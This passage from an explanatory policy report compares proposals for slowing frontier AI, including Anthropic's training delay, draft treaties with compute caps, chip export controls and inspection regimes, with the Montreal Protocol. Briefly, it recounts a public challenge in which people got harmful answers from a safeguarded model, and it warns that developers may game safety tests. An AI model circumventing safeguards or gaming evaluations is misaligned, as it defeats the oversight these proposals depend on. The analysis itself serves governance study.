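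Good intentions may be a weak defence if competitors made an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court thought Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was harmful.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share the results of safety tests, for example, but guidance would offer less protection for a pact to delay models, because private plaintiffs could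 still sue.

Limits set by government would avoid the problem with competition law. Governments decided how much CFC makers could produce, so the companies didn't have to agree on it among themselves. The law also generally allows companies to lobby together for such limits. Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, but it doesn't forbid a company to slow down alone, so it doesn't explain why any one developer keeps going at full speed.

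### Who would profit from a slowdown?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who both make this argument. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea within days of Amodei's essay.

The leaders could gain in two ways. First, they could spend less. Suppose five companies each spend $100 billion a year to keep up with one another. If all five halve their spending, each saves $50 billion a year and none loses its place, while customers wait longer for better models. Second, the leaders could keep newcomers out. If testing a model costs $50 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

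The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* concentrates on the second danger. It objects to Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, because it expects this to hurt companies whose models anyone can download and run. It compares the proposal to letting drug companies design the approval process for the generic drugs that compete with theirs.

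The investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think such a company should decide how fast everyone else may develop AI.

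The critics are right that there is a conflict of interest, but this does not show that slowing down would be a mistake. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and its support for limits on them still helped the ozone layer. The details of a rule matter more than the motives of its supporters. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The critics would have a much stronger case if every developer had to pass the same expensive tests, however weak its models.

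### Talks between governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

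A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not slow either country's developers or show how fast they were advancing. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may preserve the American lead, but they give China a reason to doubt that an agreement to slow down would be fair.

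The United Nations created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who summarize the evidence on AI, excluding military uses, without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others exchange views. Neither body can require a country to do anything. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

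Governments have also held AI summits. At the first, in Britain in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The emphasis then shifted towards economic benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the main statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, and India named the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The summits have produced declarations and the Seoul promises, but no binding limits on development.

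In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House concluded that better summits would not end the deadlock. They argued that the United States had no incentive to accept international limits on its industry, because it could regulate at home if it wanted to, and that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its models and training. China's objection is a serious difficulty for Amodei's plan, which relies on such access to check that companies keep their promises. The EU had retreated from strict regulation for fear of losing growth and provoking the United States, and many poorer countries cared more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.

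Wilkinson and colleagues expected rapid progress only after a crisis. The incidents of summer 2026 were a mild test of this idea, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Within about two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, companies had paused some training and signed the White House accord, and the two governments were working on a hotline. All of these steps were voluntary or required little sacrifice. The crises Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets, would put governments under far more pressure.

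### Has anyone accepted a cost that others did not share?

OpenAI lost training time to its pauses, and Anthropic gave up new product features for a while, so that each could repair its own security after it had failed. Similarly, an airline that grounds its planes to fix a fault loses money, but it would risk losing more if it kept flying them.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is a better candidate. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called it "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would be almost half of it.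 The delay did not depend on rivals doing the same.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

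How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly each model could otherwise help produce the next. If that takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by 13 percent. The table shows other cases, assuming that all progress stops during the wait.

| Time each model needs to produce the next | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
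| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |
| 10 days | 58% slower | 86% slower | 90% slower |

A short wait therefore slows a company only a little now, but would slow it much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The actual effect would be smaller than these figures, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up by delaying for six weeks. Nobody outside the company knows for certain when it would otherwise have started training, much as nobody could be sure which wind farms would have been built without Kyoto's credits. The METR staff inside the company may be able to check. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors may have been reacting to other news.

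The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

Amodei hopes that restraint will spread by example. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have much influence, and that staying there also encourages others to race. He thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts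 its own interests.

OpenAI quickly copied the practice of embedding evaluators, but this hurts a company far less than falling behind. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. If a rival has released a stronger model by then, a second delay would hurt Anthropic much more than the first.

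## Which parts of the Montreal Protocol could an AI agreement use?

So far developers have slowed down only when they chose to. A treaty could bind all of them, and because governments would set the limits, it would also avoid the antitrust problem. Researchers have written several proposals that borrow mainly from nuclear arms control and civil aviation, but many of the proposed rules have a counterpart in the Montreal Protocol.

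### Two draft treaties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of the current race. Their draft agreement limits the compute anyone may use to train a model. It measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

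| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model in 2024, so developers have already passed the level at which the ban starts. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared data centre under international monitoring. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council on which each has a veto.

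Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less drastic Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It also sets a compute threshold, but developers may cross it if they accept oversight. Government AI safety institutes would test their models during training, and accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause.

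| Feature of the Montreal Protocol | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restriction against non-parties | Yes, on chips and the machines that make them | No |
| Fund for poorer countries | No, but members may own and use chips under supervision | No |
| Extra time for poorer countries | No | No |
| Expert assessment | Yes, by a technical body | Yes, by AI safety institutes |
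| Adjustable limits | Yes | Yes |
| Exemptions | Yes, for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses judged safe | No, not even for an international laboratory |
| Monitoring | Yes, with inspectors in data centres | Yes, with inspections and reports from cloud companies |
| Terms for leaving | 12 months' notice, and the country must give up its chips | Not specified |

Neither draft gives developing countries ten extra years to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did. A few more years of CFC use in India did limited damage, but unrestricted AI development anywhere could produce the model that the treaty is meant to prevent in that time.

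### Withholding chips

AI chips could give a treaty more leverage than CFCs gave the Montreal Protocol, because very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need.

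Because a few countries control the chip supply, an AI agreement could get past the participation tipping point more easily. Barrett and Dannenberg's model treats every country as an equally important trading partner, so more than half of the other countries must join before an outsider has enough to lose by staying out. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could cut off most of the world from chips by themselves.

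In the draft, members may normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Selling chip-making machines requires the whole council's approval, even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave, whereas chips become outdated within a few years. Outsiders could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres through cloud services, though members could end this access too. Renting gives members more control than selling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, while a country that has bought chips can keep using them.

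Members would also have their own reason to enforce the ban, because selling chips to an outsider could help it build the dangerous model members have given up, much as buying CFCs from outsiders would have undone members' cuts. But chipmakers would lose sales and would probably lobby for exceptions.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a scheme that also restricts access to markets. They took the idea partly from aviation. The UN's civil aviation agency checks how well each country oversees its airlines, and if a country falls short, the United States can ban that country's airlines from its airports. The AI version would work as follows:

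1. Governments agree on minimum standards. Countries might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the company that trains it, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. A new International AI Organization certifies the countries that adopt and enforce these standards. It inspects governments instead of companies, which makes it easier for developers to protect their secrets.
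3. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell them chips.
4. A country that doesn't enforce these bans loses its own certificate.

The last rule addresses the weakness that Barrett found in trade bans. Suppose 99 countries in the 100-country example have joined and one refuses. Each member gives up 0.1 by not trading with the outsider, so each is tempted to make an exception. If a member that makes an exception also loses its trade with the 98 other members, it loses 9.8.

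Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the treaty. But Barrett assumes that governments can act together when they would all gain, and all 99 would gain by agreeing to let the outsider trade. The rule makes it harder for members to abandon the ban quietly, but they could still vote to do so.

The scheme could also unravel if a major market left. If the United States left, for example, every remaining member would have to refuse products that use American AI, and many would probably prefer to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets might lead other members to leave.

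The import ban has the same practical problem as the Montreal Protocol's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs. A car designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car. Controls on chips would be much easier to enforce.

A larger gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to take longer and think civilian rules could be a useful trial run. But fear of a rival's military advantage is one of the main reasons to race, and a government could escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

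### China's own chips

A chip ban would put less pressure on a country that can make its own chips. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But the gap may not last. In December the news site TechNode reported DeepSeek as saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so this doesn't show that China can do without foreign chips.

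Better algorithms also help whoever has fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a data centre with 7 percent of another's capacity could do in about two and a half years what the larger one can do today. Withholding chips might therefore delay a determined country by a few years without stopping it.

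The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it can't threaten to start. It could offer to lift the restrictions, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could normally buy chips as a member. But Amodei wants to keep the export controls, and the offer will be worth less as Huawei's chips improve.

Both draft treaties need China as a founding member, so their trade restrictions would mainly affect other countries. China's chip industry would still matter, because the restrictions would fail if China joined but kept selling chips to non-members.

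### Models that anyone can copy

Trade restrictions work on things that have to cross a border, but a model is a file, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and many of these were already public. Their draft would let people keep using them but ban anyone from retraining them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

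The Montreal Protocol also did not restrict the CFCs already inside refrigerators. Those CFCs eventually leak out, but people can keep copying an AI model indefinitely. Keeping a model secret may not be enough to prevent this, since Trager and colleagues warn that determined governments could steal it. A treaty can stop non-members from getting new models only if members also protect the ones they have, which is why the Conditional AI Safety Treaty includes security audits.

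### Sharing the benefits

The Multilateral Fund paid companies in poorer countries to stop using CFCs. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a limit on training would cost them little directly, but they might worry about missing out on AI's benefits. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international organization could share safe AI technology with them and monitor companies for governments that lack the experts to do so. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives for joining. They cite an argument that leading countries might agree to share because it would help their companies win new customers.

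None of these proposals includes a fund with a budget and a rule for who gets paid. The ozone fund can work out what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but nobody can calculate what a country loses when a drug goes undiscovered because a more capable model was never built. Developers and investors in the United States and China would bear the biggest identifiable losses. Poorer countries are not going to compensate them, so their own governments might have to. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it.

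Sharing AI can also spread the danger. A country that receives a powerful model might adapt it for cyberattacks, whereas a factory that has learned to make refrigerators without CFCs doesn't threaten the ozone layer. Nuclear cooperation had a similar problem, and some countries are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn technological secrets. Letting countries use a model in a monitored data centre, without giving them a copy, would be safer, but they would depend on whoever runs the data centre.

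### What would an AI panel measure?

The Montreal Protocol's experts could compare the damage done by a tonne of each chemical, but an AI panel has no such scale. The best substitute so far is training compute, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

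Testing the models themselves would be better if the tests were reliable, but small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results significantly, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that if a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. He suggests designing tests that would show conclusively whether a model is dangerous, such as a randomized trial of whether it could help people without expertise make a bioweapon.

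Other industries can set numerical targets. The American nuclear regulator's goal is for new reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Engineers can estimate that chance by studying how pumps, valves and pipes fail. No one can yet do the same for a frontier model, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers asking an expert council for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, with and without a treaty. Governments might not accept the answer as binding, because some would worry more about unemployment than about losing control of AI, and some would tolerate more risk than others. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by having experts advise and the parties decide. Its experts can still have conflicts of interest, which would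 be even harder to manage for AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

### Limits that loosen over time

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a vote that binds everyone. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the compute cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could block it.

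A veto does more damage in an AI agreement than in an ozone treaty. If the parties do nothing, a limit on CFCs stays just as strict, but a compute cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The table shows this weakening, assuming the threefold yearly improvement continues. It also shows how long the training would take on 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored data centre.

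| Years after the cap takes effect | Compute needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |

The parties could review the cap often. Scholefield and colleagues mention proposals for reviews every year or even every couple of months, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires them at least every four years. The parties could also schedule reductions in advance, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs, so that the cap fell to a third of its previous level each year unless they decided otherwise. But a falling cap would apply to smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They are not sure anyone could monitor them, and they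 think it would be wrong to try.

They therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, as well as work on better AI chips. One sudden advance could do as much as years of steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a cap last.

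Enforcing such a ban would mean keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them and work inside the riskiest organizations, but a small team with ordinary computers might still escape notice. The Montreal Protocol never faced this problem because progress in chemistry helped countries comply, which gave governments good reason to encourage it.

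### Are there safer substitutes?

People who own refrigerators don't care which gas keeps their food cold, and a hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need an AI system that can also write software and make long-term plans. Scher and colleagues would encourage such specialized systems and let the technical body approve large training runs for uses it considers safe. This approval process resembles the Montreal Protocol's exemption for essential uses, and it could be abused as the looser exemption for methyl bromide was. For example, a company might say it was training a model to discover drugs when the model could do many other things.

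Specialized systems also can't replace everything that frontier developers hope to sell, because these companies are trying to build AI that can do almost any job. The closest equivalent to a new refrigerant would be a general AI system with strong evidence that it is safe.

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed getting such evidence by extracting the algorithms that a model has learned and proving mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Finke suggests that a treaty could make success a condition for relaxing its limits, but notes that many people in the industry treat the problem as intractable.

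Chemists could establish that HFCs contain no chlorine before anyone sold them. The evidence that existing AI safeguards work is much weaker. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

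A treaty might still create demand for safer AI, as the Montreal Protocol seems to have done for CFC substitutes. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer that showed its model was safe could continue while its rivals had to pause, so safety research could be very profitable. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a smaller reward because it bans large general models even if their developer has made them safe.

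With a larger reward at stake, Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions a treaty sets, whether or not this makes AI safer. If the institutes can't tell good evidence from bad, the treaty will reward the companies that are best at passing tests.

### What can inspectors verify?

Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms because they are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. The table gives the judgements of Scher and colleagues.

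| What inspectors want to know | Can they find out? |
|---|---|
| Where the data centres with 100,000 H100 chips are | Yes, from their size and power use |
| Where those with 10,000 are | Probably |
| Where those with 1,000 are | Unclear |
| Where groups of fewer than 100 chips are | Very difficult |
| Whether a known data centre is training a new model | Yes, with continuous access |
| Whether an existing model is doing banned research | Much harder |
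| Whether a few people are developing a new kind of AI | Might be impossible |

Inspectors can distinguish training from ordinary use partly because chips have to exchange much more data during training. Chips connected by slow cables can run an existing model but can't easily train a new one. This was true of the training methods developers used in 2025, but new methods might change it. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips could let inspectors work remotely, but Scher and colleagues think these would take two to five years to develop. Scholefield and colleagues consider such devices the least feasible form of verification, and the tracking of customs and financial records the most feasible.

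A secret training run uses power and gives off heat while it lasts, but unlike secret CFC-11 production, it leaves nothing in the atmosphere for scientists to discover later. The ozone layer could also withstand a few years' delay in finding out who was responsible, whereas a dangerous model might cause a disaster within months.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a country to open a suspicious site within 24 hours. But every member of the council must agree to the inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services and offers asylum to whistleblowers. A veto would arouse suspicion but keep the other side from finding out whether the suspicion was justified.

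Routine monitoring would also be intrusive. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing before anyone used more than 10²² FLOP to train a model. Chatham House thought China could not accept outside access to its models and training, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

### Leaving the treaty

Finke surveyed how earlier treaties allow their members to leave.

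| Treaty | Notice required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | None |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships | 2 years, after an initial period of about 14 years | Japan |

None of the treaties in the survey includes conditions for lifting its restrictions. An AI treaty may need them, since members will want the benefits of more capable models once they can have them safely. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to research before they agreed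 on any limits. Finke would set limits before the research is done, because AI advances too fast to delay them.

Finke also recommends letting a member leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to catch up with the members and is about to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If members had to wait longer than that to leave, the outsider could overtake them while they were still bound by the limits. Four months is fairly short by past standards, since about 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice.

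This protects members against an outsider but not against one another. A member that already had large data centres could start training a more capable model on the day its notice ended. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice for this reason, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines. But a country that leaves because it no longer trusts the others is unlikely to do that before leaving.

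If it refused, the draft would permit sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. The Montreal Protocol needed no such measures because a country that left would lose trade. The threat of strikes might deter a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start a nuclear war. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

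### Would arms control be a better model?

Finke considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent for an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues also take most of their precedents from arms control. This makes sense because the two countries that matter most in AI are military rivals, and neither would give up an important weapon to protect its exports. Arms control treaties also deal directly with the fear that the other side will cheat. Under START, for example, inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years, and the two sides shared data from their missile tests.

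Arms control also shows that rivals will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. The Washington Naval Treaty made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and START required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. A common compute cap would be a similar sacrifice for the United States, since its developers would have to stop while others caught up. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead.

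The Montreal Protocol can also succeed despite some violations. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover even though some CFC-11 was produced illegally. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty might have to prevent every serious violation.

But arms control has not met that standard either. India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Arms control treaties have also not lasted as well as the Montreal Protocol. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the last successor to START has expired.

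Counting weapons is also simpler than supervising AI. Governments own their missiles, which have only one purpose, whereas companies own most AI chips and can use the same chip to serve customers or to train a new model. Nuclear inspectors have some experience with this problem, because uranium can fuel either a power station or a bomb. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras. In return for accepting such inspections, countries may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

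That bargain is quite close to the Montreal Protocol's. Both treaties offer members something useful and restrict what outsiders can buy. This approach suits the many countries that want AI but are not trying to lead the race. The United States and China would need verification like START's before either would trust the other to stop. They would probably have to agree on verification first, because a ban on selling chips to outsiders would do little if one of them ignored it.
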